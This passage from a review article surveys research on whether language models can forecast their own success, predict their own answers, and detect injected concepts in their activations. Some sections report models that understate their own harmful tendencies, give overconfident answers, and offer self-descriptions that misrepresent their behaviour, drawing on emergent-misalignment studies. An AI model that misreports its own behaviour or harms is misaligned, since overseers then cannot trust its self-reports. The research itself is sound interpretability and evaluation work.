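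The successful learners improved only slightly at telling feasible tasks from infeasible ones. They earned more mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. Their forecasts fell much less than their acceptance rates, and every model's average forecast remained above 50%. The small drop in forecasts had a large effect on acceptance rates because the models were risk-averse and turned down some contracts they rated as slightly favourable.

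Barkan and colleagues also found that each model closely followed a rule of accepting contracts when its forecast was above a certain level and declining the rest. This suggests that the stated percentages help predict how a model will act. The models mostly chose sensibly given their forecasts, but the forecasts were too high.

The choice of tasks limits what the experiment can show about self-knowledge. For most of the models, the contracts came from 271 tasks that every tested model had passed and 193 that every tested model had failed. A model could therefore do well by estimating how difficult a task was for models in general, even if it could not identify its own particular weaknesses.

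### Forecasts during the work

An agent that can't predict failure before starting a task might still detect it partway through, which would let a user stop the job early. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the target of a mid-task forecast as the probability that the whole task will eventually succeed, given everything that has happened so far. Asking whether the latest step was correct works less well, because a long task can have many valid routes.

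Barkan and colleagues asked for this kind of forecast in their third experiment, which used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In each task, an agent has to fix a reported problem in an existing codebase. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls, and after each one it estimated its chance of success. The researchers tested ten set-ups of OpenAI and Claude models, some of which differed only in whether the model could reason.

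For most set-ups, the forecasts did not improve as the agents got to know the task, although the researchers had expected them to. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less so. Discrimination was significantly better after the work than after the first step for four of the ten set-ups, all using OpenAI models. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose early on and then fell below its starting level. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose gradually on the ones they went on to fail.

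Reasoning did not help. The reasoning models did about as well as the others or worse, on both overconfidence and discrimination.

Kaddour and colleagues found a different pattern in newer models on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks. A second agent, built on the same model as the one doing the work, made the forecasts. Before the work began, this agent could read the code but not run or change it. Later it reviewed the unfinished work and then the finished patch (the proposed code change). Each cell below gives the average forecast, with the AUROC in brackets.

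| When | GPT-5.2-Codex (solved 35%) | Gemini 3 Pro (solved 22%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (solved 27%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters of the way | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After finishing | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
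| After finishing, told to look for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

In Kaddour and colleagues' study, confidence fell during the work, most sharply for Claude Opus 4.5. By the three-quarter mark, its forecasts were 10 points too low and barely distinguished success from failure. Its confidence had dropped by 46 points on tasks it would solve and by 38 on tasks it would fail, so a user who stopped jobs when confidence fell would have abandoned tasks it was going to solve. The forecasts came from a separate reviewer, to whom a half-finished patch may look bad, whereas Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work.

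All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before starting than when reviewing the finished patch in the ordinary way. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval for the first forecast's AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75. One task, adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, suggests how a finished patch can mislead a model. Before the work, the forecasting agent gave a 45% chance of success, because the exact name of an internal option was hard to know without outside documentation. After reading a plausible patch, it gave 82%, but the patch failed.

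Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence for every model. But it lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts by 11 points on good patches and 12 on bad ones, so it didn't help distinguish between them. Kaddour and colleagues got far better calibration by statistically adjusting the ordinary forecasts to fit the known results. But with an AUROC of 0.58, the adjusted forecasts must mostly be close to 35%, a figure a user could have learned from the model's record.

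### Choices instead of percentages

A model asked for its chance of success may state a percentage because it sounds appropriate, without drawing on any signal of its own uncertainty. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids stated percentages by adapting a method from animal research. Some experiments let the animal skip a trial. If it mostly skips the trials it would have got wrong, it seems to have some sense of its own uncertainty.

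In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model tries to get the highest team score by either answering each hard question or passing it to a teammate. The prompt shows how the teammate did on earlier questions. Ackerman had already tested each model on the game's questions and could therefore check whether it delegated the ones it had got wrong.

Some questions look hard to anyone, so Ackerman controlled for subject, answer type, human difficulty ratings, question length and the share of non-letter characters. For some models, Ackerman also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The resulting partial correlation measures how strongly a model's earlier success on a question predicts its choice to answer it, once these cues are accounted for.

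Across 17 models and four question sets, the highest partial correlation was 0.3, so earlier success accounted for at most about 9% (0.3 squared) of the remaining variation. Many models showed a statistically significant effect, and newer ones tended to do better, but few did so on all four sets.

Earlier success is a crude measure of confidence, since a model can be confidently wrong. Ackerman therefore also used the probabilities that some models had assigned to the multiple-choice options in the first test. A model that spread its probability evenly across the options was presumably unsure. The best model reached nearly 0.5 by this measure.

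The visible cues often predicted the models' choices at least as well as the confidence measures did, and models sometimes misread the cues. Several models were more likely to delegate factual questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. OpenAI's models nearly always kept more questions for themselves than they should have. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what its better member would have scored alone, by 5.4 points on a set of science questions and 8.6 on a set of factual ones.

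Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model learns that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, but doesn't see that answer, and has to give a different one. For comparison, Ackerman told models only that their first response had been lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but the increase was at most half of what it should have been.

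The controls in the Delegate Game cover only the cues that Ackerman measured. Ackerman acknowledges that a developer might also have taught a model which subjects it is weak in, although models did just as well on obscure facts, where such training is unlikely. The evidence suggests that models have a real but weak internal signal of whether they will succeed, and that they use it inconsistently.

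### Newer models

The improvement that Barkan and colleagues saw among Claude models seems to have continued into early 2026. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measures calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy when responses are grouped by confidence. The gap was 0.169 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6, close to the one human tester's 0.053. Progress was uneven, since Claude Opus 4.5 had a larger gap than the older Opus 4.1.

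Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a later model, is less encouraging. It mentions "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. If so, the model sometimes sounds overconfident because it fails to express its internal doubt, rather than because it has none.

A model can decline to answer a factual question, much as it can decline a contract. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error.

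Late-2026 models have also forecast how long their work will take. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol how long each of 222 tasks would take, then timed the models in separate runs with no time limit. The median forecast was 15 minutes for each model, but the median run took 13 minutes for Fable 5.1, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol.

In time forecasts, as in forecasts of success, a consistent bias is a separate fault from distinguishing poorly between tasks. Sol's time forecasts were about three times too long on average, but they grew almost in proportion to the actual times, so dividing them by three would remove most of the bias. Individual forecasts were still unreliable, and even Fable 5.1's were typically off by a factor of 2.6.

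These models overestimated how long their own tasks would take, whereas people tend to underestimate. A model's overconfidence about success therefore doesn't have to come from general optimism about its abilities. In a preliminary test, Claude Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional would need about four times as long as it would itself, and Sol estimated about three times as long as its own time, so the models weren't simply quoting human working times.

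## Does a model know its own behaviour better than an outsider does?

Predicting whether a model will succeed means guessing both what it will answer and whether that answer is right. A model could predict its own answer exactly and still misjudge its chances because it has the facts wrong. To test the first guess alone, researchers ask a model to predict a feature of its answer that is unrelated to correctness, then check whether an outsider predicts that feature equally well.

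Call the model whose answers are in question A. Researchers collect A's answers to many prompts and train A to predict features of them. They train a second model, B, on the same examples, and then give both models new prompts. The result is a margin:

margin = A's accuracy in predicting A − B's accuracy in predicting A

Binder and colleagues' test compares how well two models, A and B, predict A's behaviour. Both are given the same evidence about that behaviour, so if A consistently does better, it presumably has a source of information that B lacks, which would be privileged access.

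### Predicting the second letter of an answer

Suppose the prompt is "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji", which has no correct answer, and A replies "Togo". In a separate conversation, the researchers quote the same prompt and ask A what the second character of its response would be. A must answer "o" without writing out any reasoning first. A model that would have replied "Chad" should answer "h", so knowledge of countries isn't enough to answer correctly.

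The researchers ask for a letter rather than the whole response because A could produce the whole response by ignoring the hypothetical wording and answering the quoted prompt. Other questions ask whether a number would be even, or whether A would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options.

Binder and colleagues trained each model on 30,000 examples from six datasets and tested it on six others. For example, a model might be trained on the second letters of Wikipedia continuations and tested on lists of animals. Before this training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Training raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%, and that of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B from 26.4% to 48.5%.

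GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own answers more accurately than the other did. GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama's answers with 31.8% accuracy, about 17 points below Llama itself. Llama predicted GPT-4o's answers with 36.6% accuracy, about 13 points below GPT-4o itself. A difference in general ability can't explain both margins. GPT-4 also had an advantage in predicting itself, but GPT-3.5's was only 0.8 points. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap.

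Llama was also better at predicting how its answers would vary. Suppose that a model, when asked for an animal, says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. A perfect predictor would put the probability that the answer's second letter is "a" at 70%. On lists of animals, Llama's probabilities after training were off by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 21.3 for the outsider. The training examples contained only the most likely answer to each prompt, so Llama could not have copied the other probabilities from them.

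In a follow-up, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by training it further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the new examples included questions about the model itself, and the training also shifted its answers to prompts outside the new training set. On prompts where its answer had changed, it predicted the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. If it had merely memorised a description of itself, it should have predicted the old answer more often.

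The effect disappeared on harder tasks. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a response. Self-simulation would explain this, since a model might work out a single word in one pass through its network, but not a whole story. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would sway its answer. It was right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o trained on Llama's behaviour was right 76.5% of the time.

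Users would care far more about whether a model gives in under pressure than about the second letter of its answer. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks where the method works have no practical use, because anyone who wants to know what a model would answer can run it and look.

### Could similarity explain the margin?

GPT-4o and Llama differ in their training data and in many other ways. If model B predicts model A's behaviour partly by relying on what B itself would say, it will often be wrong, whereas A will be right when it does the same thing. A's advantage would then come from similarity, and a near-twin of A might predict A just as well without access to A's internal states.

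*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested whether models know their own behaviour better than an outsider does, using 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. Some pairs of models differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. The researchers did not train the models to predict themselves. Because the models were open, the researchers could read the probability each one assigned to any sentence and compare it with the answer the model gave when asked.

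Take the sentences "The cats are asleep" (S₁) and "The cats is asleep" (S₂). A model's direct preference is

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

which is positive if the model finds the first sentence more probable. The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured one reply over the other. If A can introspect, its stated judgements should follow its own probabilities more closely than they follow a near-twin's.

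Across 294 sentence pairs on which the models differed, a model's judgements matched the probabilities of similar models somewhat better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would predict. Even within one model, the correlation between judgements and probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The models still judged grammar well, so they had understood the questions.

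A second experiment, in which models were asked which of two words better continued a text, had the same result. The texts were Wikipedia passages, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The last two kinds have no correct continuation, so two models could not agree on them merely because both were right.

This is good evidence that a model's verbal judgement of a sentence is not a readout of its own probabilities. It is weaker evidence against introspection, because the prompts were about English, not the model. A model that answers "which is the better sentence?" from its knowledge of grammar is doing what the user asked. The study also does not directly contradict Binder and colleagues, since their models did poorly before training too.

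Lindsey accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned abstractions, but doesn't regard it as proof of introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) similarly argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient, because a model uses its internal states for everything it does, including tasks nobody calls introspection, such as classifying a review as positive. They argue that to introspect, a model must also represent something about those states, which self-simulation doesn't require.

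Someone who only wants good predictions can ignore that extra condition. The similarity objection matters more to them because it implies that a closely related model could predict the model's behaviour as well as the model itself can.

### The dispute over sampling temperature

Comșa and Shanahan's disagreement with Song and colleagues over sampling temperature also depends on what an outsider could infer. Comșa and Shanahan chose temperature because it has no human counterpart, so a model can't answer by imitating people's accounts of their own minds. When they asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one. When the prompt included the fact that it had one, it listed the typical features of high- and low-temperature text and, in a low-temperature run, correctly inferred a low setting from the style of its replies.

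Comșa and Shanahan knew that this is an inference from text. They draw on philosophical accounts in which people understand their own minds with the same theory they apply to everyone else. On such accounts, the fact that an outsider could reach the same answer in the same way is not an objection.

Song and colleagues also found that the topic of the text easily skewed the models' guesses about their temperature. Three of the four models reported a high temperature more often after writing about unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) than after writing about elephants. In the test where models did no better than chance, their reports would probably not meet even Comșa and Shanahan's definition, which requires accuracy.

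Song and colleagues' definition requires a self-report to be more reliable than any outside method that takes about as much computation. A third party with access to Llama could give it the list of countries and read the second letter of its output. This would take about as much computation as asking Llama to predict the letter, and would be far more reliable. Read strictly, the definition would therefore disqualify Binder and colleagues' result. Song and colleagues still cite that result as evidence of privileged access, so they presumably have in mind an outsider who cannot run the model.

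### Tests on other kinds of behaviour

Later studies have made this comparison across a wider range of behaviour. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) introduces Introspect-Bench, a set of 796 problems in four tasks, and uses it to test models that had not been trained to predict their own behaviour.

In the first task, the model predicts the word at a given position, up to the tenth, in its future response. In the second, it predicts which option it would choose after reasoning about an ethical dilemma. In the third, it sees one of its own responses and picks which of five similarly worded questions produced it. In the fourth, it writes clues to a secret word, which a fresh copy of the model has to guess.

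On average, models scored higher on their own behaviour than other models did (p = 0.021). But the other models had not trained on the target's answers, so they had little information beyond a general idea of how a language model would respond. Binder and colleagues gave their outside models thousands of examples, so a model's advantage over them is much harder to attribute to missing information. The party game also distinguished poorly between models, since every score was above 90%.

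On the dilemma task, the predictions that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made without reasoning were much closer to the choices it made after reasoning than its snap answers were. Naphade and colleagues take this as proof that the model has latent access to its long-term behaviour. However, asking for a prediction may make a model consider the dilemma more carefully, which could improve its predictions even if it knew nothing about itself. Their own analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, fits this explanation. When asked to predict its own choice, Qwen3-32B spread its attention more widely over the text, which they suggest leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma.

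Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked models to predict what would happen if someone edited the prompt. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B described a short computer program, and 26 of its 30 responses misstated the range of numbers that one function returns. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", only one of 30 responses contained the mistake. A model with good self-knowledge should be able to predict that the new names would change its answer.

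Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on such questions about themselves and, separately, about each other. Training helped considerably, but each model learned to answer about the other as accurately as the other did about itself. These are small models, and GPT-3.5 also had almost no advantage over an outsider in the second-letter test, so larger models might do better. But Binder and colleagues also found no advantage when they tested a 70-billion-parameter model on predicting the effect of hints and challenges.

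Two other studies found that the model itself had an advantage. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what their internal features encode, how their activations affect one another, and which input words influence an answer. They checked the descriptions with established interpretability methods, which measure these things from outside. Training a model to explain itself generally worked better than training a different model to explain it, even when that other model was much more capable.

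*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of its behaviour helps a separate model predict that behaviour. A model's own explanations consistently helped more than those from models in other families, including stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from the model having seen its own written reasoning, which the other models had not. But Google's Gemma 3 models, the only ones tested that don't reason before answering, also had a significant advantage.

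### Single answers and general habits

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether models know how they tend to behave, which is a different ability from predicting a single answer. They measured how often, in many conditions, each of 12 model set-ups showed behaviours such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure. They then compared several ways of predicting those rates. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions followed the measured rates perfectly, and 0 that they did not follow them at all.

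| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given those questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models, given those questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
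| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The outsider made better use of the model's record than the model did. In the tests of whether an agent follows a company's policies, about 97% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model, so the models did have distinctive habits to report. But those tests involve long interactions and the models saw only the opening situation, so some of their errors may reflect the difficulty of predicting a long conversation.

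Asking questions in the second person also biased the answers. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models about "you", the predicted rate of harmful behaviour was about 15 points lower than when they asked about AI agents in general. A model's assurance that it would not do something harmful is therefore weak evidence that it won't.

Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder and colleagues' training. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy in predicting features of individual answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, and Qwen3-30B's rose from 34.2% to 70.2%. But the models' descriptions of their general habits barely improved, with Llama's average correlation rising from 0.18 to 0.19.

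Blandfort and Pawar offer a plausible explanation. When a model predicts a single answer, the network may already be computing that answer, so training only has to teach the model to report it. But no single computation contains a rate over hundreds of situations, so the model would have to learn that rate as a separate fact, as it might learn a fact about another model.

### Habits acquired in training

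Besides training models to write insecure code, Betley and colleagues (2025) also trained models to make risk-seeking decisions. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that these models could describe their risk-seeking tendency when asked.

Later work found that such descriptions can change when the behaviour does. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 models on data known to cause broadly harmful behaviour (such as wrong answers to trivia questions), and then on data that reverses the effect. The models rated themselves as significantly more harmful after the first stage than before it or after the second, although the prompt contained no examples of their behaviour.

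Whether these models are reporting on themselves is less clear. In their grammar study, Song and colleagues point out that ordinary training text may already link insecure code with talk of writing dangerous code, so training on one could make the other more likely. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small change to the weights (a single rank-1 adapter) is enough to produce self-descriptions of this kind. Adding one fixed pattern to the model's activations reproduced the whole behavioural effect. If a single shift towards "risky" changes both the model's choices and its vocabulary, the self-description may be another effect of the training rather than an observation about it.

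Plunkett and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models on randomly generated preferences, which nothing in ordinary text could link to a description. Singh and colleagues say that the models still reported the weights behind their choices accurately, but add that they may have been retrieving stored knowledge about themselves rather than monitoring their decisions as they made them.

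A self-description learned in training can also become outdated, because training a model to describe its behaviour tends to change that behaviour. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that the descriptions can change along with the behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to say whether its answer would change if they removed a cue from the prompt, such as a hint that option A was correct. The training labels came from the model's original behaviour, and a penalty discouraged changes in that behaviour, though it still changed slightly.

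Where the old labels and the new behaviour disagreed, the model's description matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, the descriptions fitted the old behaviour better. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model can learn to reuse the computation behind an answer when describing it, but only if the labels stay reasonably close to its current behaviour. They also found evidence that this is not the whole explanation.

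To look for computation shared by the answer and the description, the researchers copied activations from one prompt into another, at one position in the network at a time. Copies that changed the answer tended to change the description in the same direction. The correlation across positions was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty.

### Do a choice and the report of it share a cause?

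Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, extended the experiment with random preferences to find out what changes inside a model when its reports become accurate. They trained models to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, might choose between two washing machines that differ in noise, price and three other attributes. The value of a machine to him is

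U = p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + … + p₅z₅

where each z is an attribute rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and each p is the random weight he gives it. The model saw only pairs of machines and the correct choices, never the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked it to state the weights. They also worked out the weights that its choices implied, using a standard statistical method (logistic regression), and checked how closely the stated weights matched them.

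Qwen3-32B learned to choose well long before it could report accurately. Early in training, the weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the true ones, but its stated weights had a correlation of only about 0.25 with the implied ones. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained it to report. Smaller models also learned to choose well but did not learn to report accurately. The stated weights of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions tended to correlate negatively with the weights implied by their choices.

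A network processes text through a sequence of layers. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of training layer by layer, they found that the later, accurate version of the model relied on preference information stored five or six layers earlier. They suspect that a model can report information only if it is available before the layers that put it into words. To test this, they retrained Qwen3-14B but changed only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers. Its reports became markedly more accurate than when they trained all 40, which supports the explanation.

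Finally, the researchers built 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair chose well for the same character, but only one reported accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of its newly trained weights contributed to the choice and to the report, and compared the two patterns. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones (95% confidence interval for the difference: 0.16 to 0.36). So the researchers could tell the two groups apart, on average, without reading the reports.

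Atkinson and colleagues built every accurate model on the same late version of Qwen3-32B and every inaccurate one on the same early version, so the similarity score could reflect some other difference between those two versions. The experiment also provides little evidence about privileged access. The researchers could recover the weights from the model's choices, so its reports might give an outsider no new information, even if the reports and choices share a cause.

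Training a model directly on correct self-reports may not create that shared cause. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary training of this kind produces "causal bypass", in which the model's report does not depend on the internal signal it is supposed to describe. Altering the signal during training fixed the problem, presumably because the model could then report correctly only by using the signal.

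## Can a model detect and report its own internal states?

Atkinson and colleagues could check their models' reports because they had chosen the hidden preferences themselves. Concept injection allows the same check on reports of a temporary internal state, because the researcher knows which concept they added.

### How concept injection works

A model's activations include a list of numbers, usually several thousand, for every token at each layer. Some patterns in these numbers correspond to concepts. For example, text about bread tends to shift the numbers in a similar way whatever its exact wording.

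Lindsey found the pattern for a word such as "bread" by giving the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recording the activations just before its reply. Much of that recording reflects the form of the request, which is the same for every word, so Lindsey subtracted the average recording for other words:

v = a(bread) − average a(other words)

Lindsey then started a conversation that had nothing to do with bread and added the pattern to the activations, h, at one layer:

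h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the injection. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The injection began just before this question and continued while the model answered. Control trials used the same prompt with no injection.

A second model graded the replies. A reply succeeded if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. The order matters because an injection makes a model talk about the concept whether or not it detects anything. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) gives the example of Golden Gate Claude, an earlier demonstration in which injecting the pattern for the bridge made the model mention the bridge incessantly. That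 model seemed to recognise its obsession only after it could read several of its own mentions.

The design addresses each of Lindsey's four criteria for introspective awareness:

| Criterion | How the injection test addresses it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The researcher knows which concept to expect |
| Grounding (the description depends on the state) | The prompt is the same with and without the injection |
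| Internality (the model does not rely on its own output) | The claim has to come before the injected word |
| Metacognitive representation (the model registers the state first) | An urge to say "bread" does not by itself answer a yes-or-no question |

### What the Claude models detected

Lindsey tested nine Claude models, the newest being Opus 4.1. In 100 control trials, none of the models claimed to detect a thought. With the injection at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network, Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials.

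Only a narrow range of injection strengths worked, with the best results at 2 and 4. At lower strengths, the model usually reported nothing. At higher strengths, the concept dominated the reply. After a strong injection of "vegetables", for example, the model wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it instead of answering the question. Still stronger injections produced garbled text.

Most trials failed even at the best settings. Sometimes the model denied detecting an injected thought but mentioned the concept anyway. After an injection of "ocean", for example, its denial added that the ocean was calm. When Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a later layer, the model began with a denial, used the word out of place, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer to yes. That reply fails the internality criterion because the model could have inferred the injection from its own sentence.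 Abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" produced the most successes.

To test whether injections make the model more likely to say yes to any question, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. Lindsey also tested whether the model claims detections because doing so lets it mention the injected concept, such as bread. In this version, the prompt invited the model to name any concept if it detected nothing, and the model still detected 18% of injections.

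The explanation in the prompt seems to matter a lot. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but the model seemed to recognise the concept in only two of the 50 replies.

Lindsey also tested whether models confuse an injected concept with something they have read. He gave the model a sentence and injected an unrelated concept into the activations for the sentence's words. The model often named the injected concept when asked what word it was thinking about, and could still copy the sentence exactly when asked to repeat it. Every Claude model performed well above chance on both tasks, though Lindsey notes that the Opus models did much worse without the instruction to answer immediately.

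The most natural of the experiments uses prefilling, in which a developer writes part of the model's reply for it. Lindsey showed Opus 4.1 a sentence about a crooked painting, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled the answer "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually replied that it was an accident. But if Lindsey injected the activation pattern for "bread" into the activations for the original sentence, the model more often said it had meant to say the word. Injecting the pattern after the prefilled word did not have this effect.

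The prefilling result suggests that the model's answer depended on traces of what it had been about to say, as well as on whether "bread" fitted the sentence. The effect was strongest at a layer just over halfway through the network and absent at the layer that worked best for injected thoughts. Lindsey concludes that models probably have several narrow mechanisms, each for a different kind of self-report.

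### Differences between models and kinds of training

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best in most of Lindsey's tests, but among the other Claude models, more capable ones did not reliably do better. The tests predate the release of Sonnet 4.5, so they don't show whether the 2026 models have improved.

Training after the initial text-prediction stage greatly affects how well a model detects injections. Lindsey tested several models that had been through only that first stage, and none detected injections more often than it raised false alarms. Lindsey also tested "helpful-only" versions of the Claude models, which Anthropic trains not to refuse requests. Some raised many false alarms, but those of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 detected injections far more often than they raised false alarms.

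*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* narrows down when in training the ability appears. The researchers tested copies of OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, that its developers had published after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, OLMo claimed to detect an injected thought more often when there was none than when there was one. After preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, its false alarms nearly disappeared, and its detection rate was about 10 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. The training data didn't have to cover any particular subject, but the pairs had to be labelled correctly, with the better answer marked as better.

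A likely explanation is that preference training teaches the model to consistently answer no by default, and an injection can override that default. Before this training, Google's Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injection in about 42% of trials, whether or not there was one. In the trained version, the researchers found groups of internal features that promote the answer "no", and earlier features that suppress those groups in response to an injection. The version without preference training lacked this circuit.

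Training can also hide a signal that the network already has. Developers often teach models to deny having thoughts or feelings. When the researchers removed the activation pattern associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. It both detected and correctly named the concept in 24.1% of trials, up from 4.6%. So a model's report that it notices nothing may reflect how it learned to talk about itself more than what its network registers.

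### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lindsey's success rate combines noticing an injection with naming the concept. In March 2026, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* measured these separately, using 821 concepts and two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each, Qwen reported detecting up to 54% of injections and Llama 32%, counting only coherent replies. Neither raised a false alarm in the control trials. But neither named the right concept in more than 14% of trials, even at its best layer for naming.

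The wrong guesses show that the models often lacked even a rough impression of the concept, which might have led them to guess "toast" or "flour" for "bread". "Apple" made up 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. The remaining guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the researchers had injected. Similarly, Lindsey found that when the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 falsely claimed to detect a thought, it most often named "apple" or "elephant".

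The correct guesses might still come from recognition, but the researchers kept injecting the concept while the model wrote its answer, which alone makes the right word more likely. They repeated the test with Qwen, this time stopping the injection just before the answer. Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but the model mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection had been in the middle or later layers.

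The timing of the guesses supports the same conclusion. "Apple" and other wrong guesses typically appeared about 12 words into Qwen's reply. Correct guesses took about 15 words when the injection was at an early layer and 43 when it was at a later one. If Qwen had recognised the concept when it detected the injection, it should have been able to name it at once. The delay makes more sense if the injection gradually pushed Qwen away from its default guess.

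In another test, the researchers wrote the concept into the conversation beforehand by making the model reply "Bread" instead of "Ok" to the instructions. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 18 points and its detection rate by up to 11. Neither model claimed an injection when the odd reply appeared without one.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also found that detecting an injected concept and naming it depend on largely different parts of Gemma. A 2026 experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that information identifying the injected concept remains in a network after the injection stops. A model may therefore carry that information without being able to report it.

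Some of the detections are doubtful too. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that it had received one itself, so the researchers focused on layers where it said yes much more often about itself. Even with one of these settings, Qwen said it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often than this about its own injected thoughts, so it does seem to detect some of them, but a general tendency to agree with strange suggestions inflates the raw rates.

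### Could it be a reaction to anything odd?

Singh and colleagues ask whether these experiments need any access to internal states at all. They re-examined two kinds of test.

A 2025 study by Ji-An and colleagues adapted biofeedback, in which people see live readings of their own heart rate or brain activity. The researchers gave a model sentences and measured its activations along some direction, such as one that separates morally acceptable acts from unacceptable ones. They labelled each sentence 0 or 1 according to the measurement, showed the model many labelled sentences, and asked it to label a new one. Because the labels came from the model's own activations, the researchers took the model's success as evidence that it could monitor those activations.

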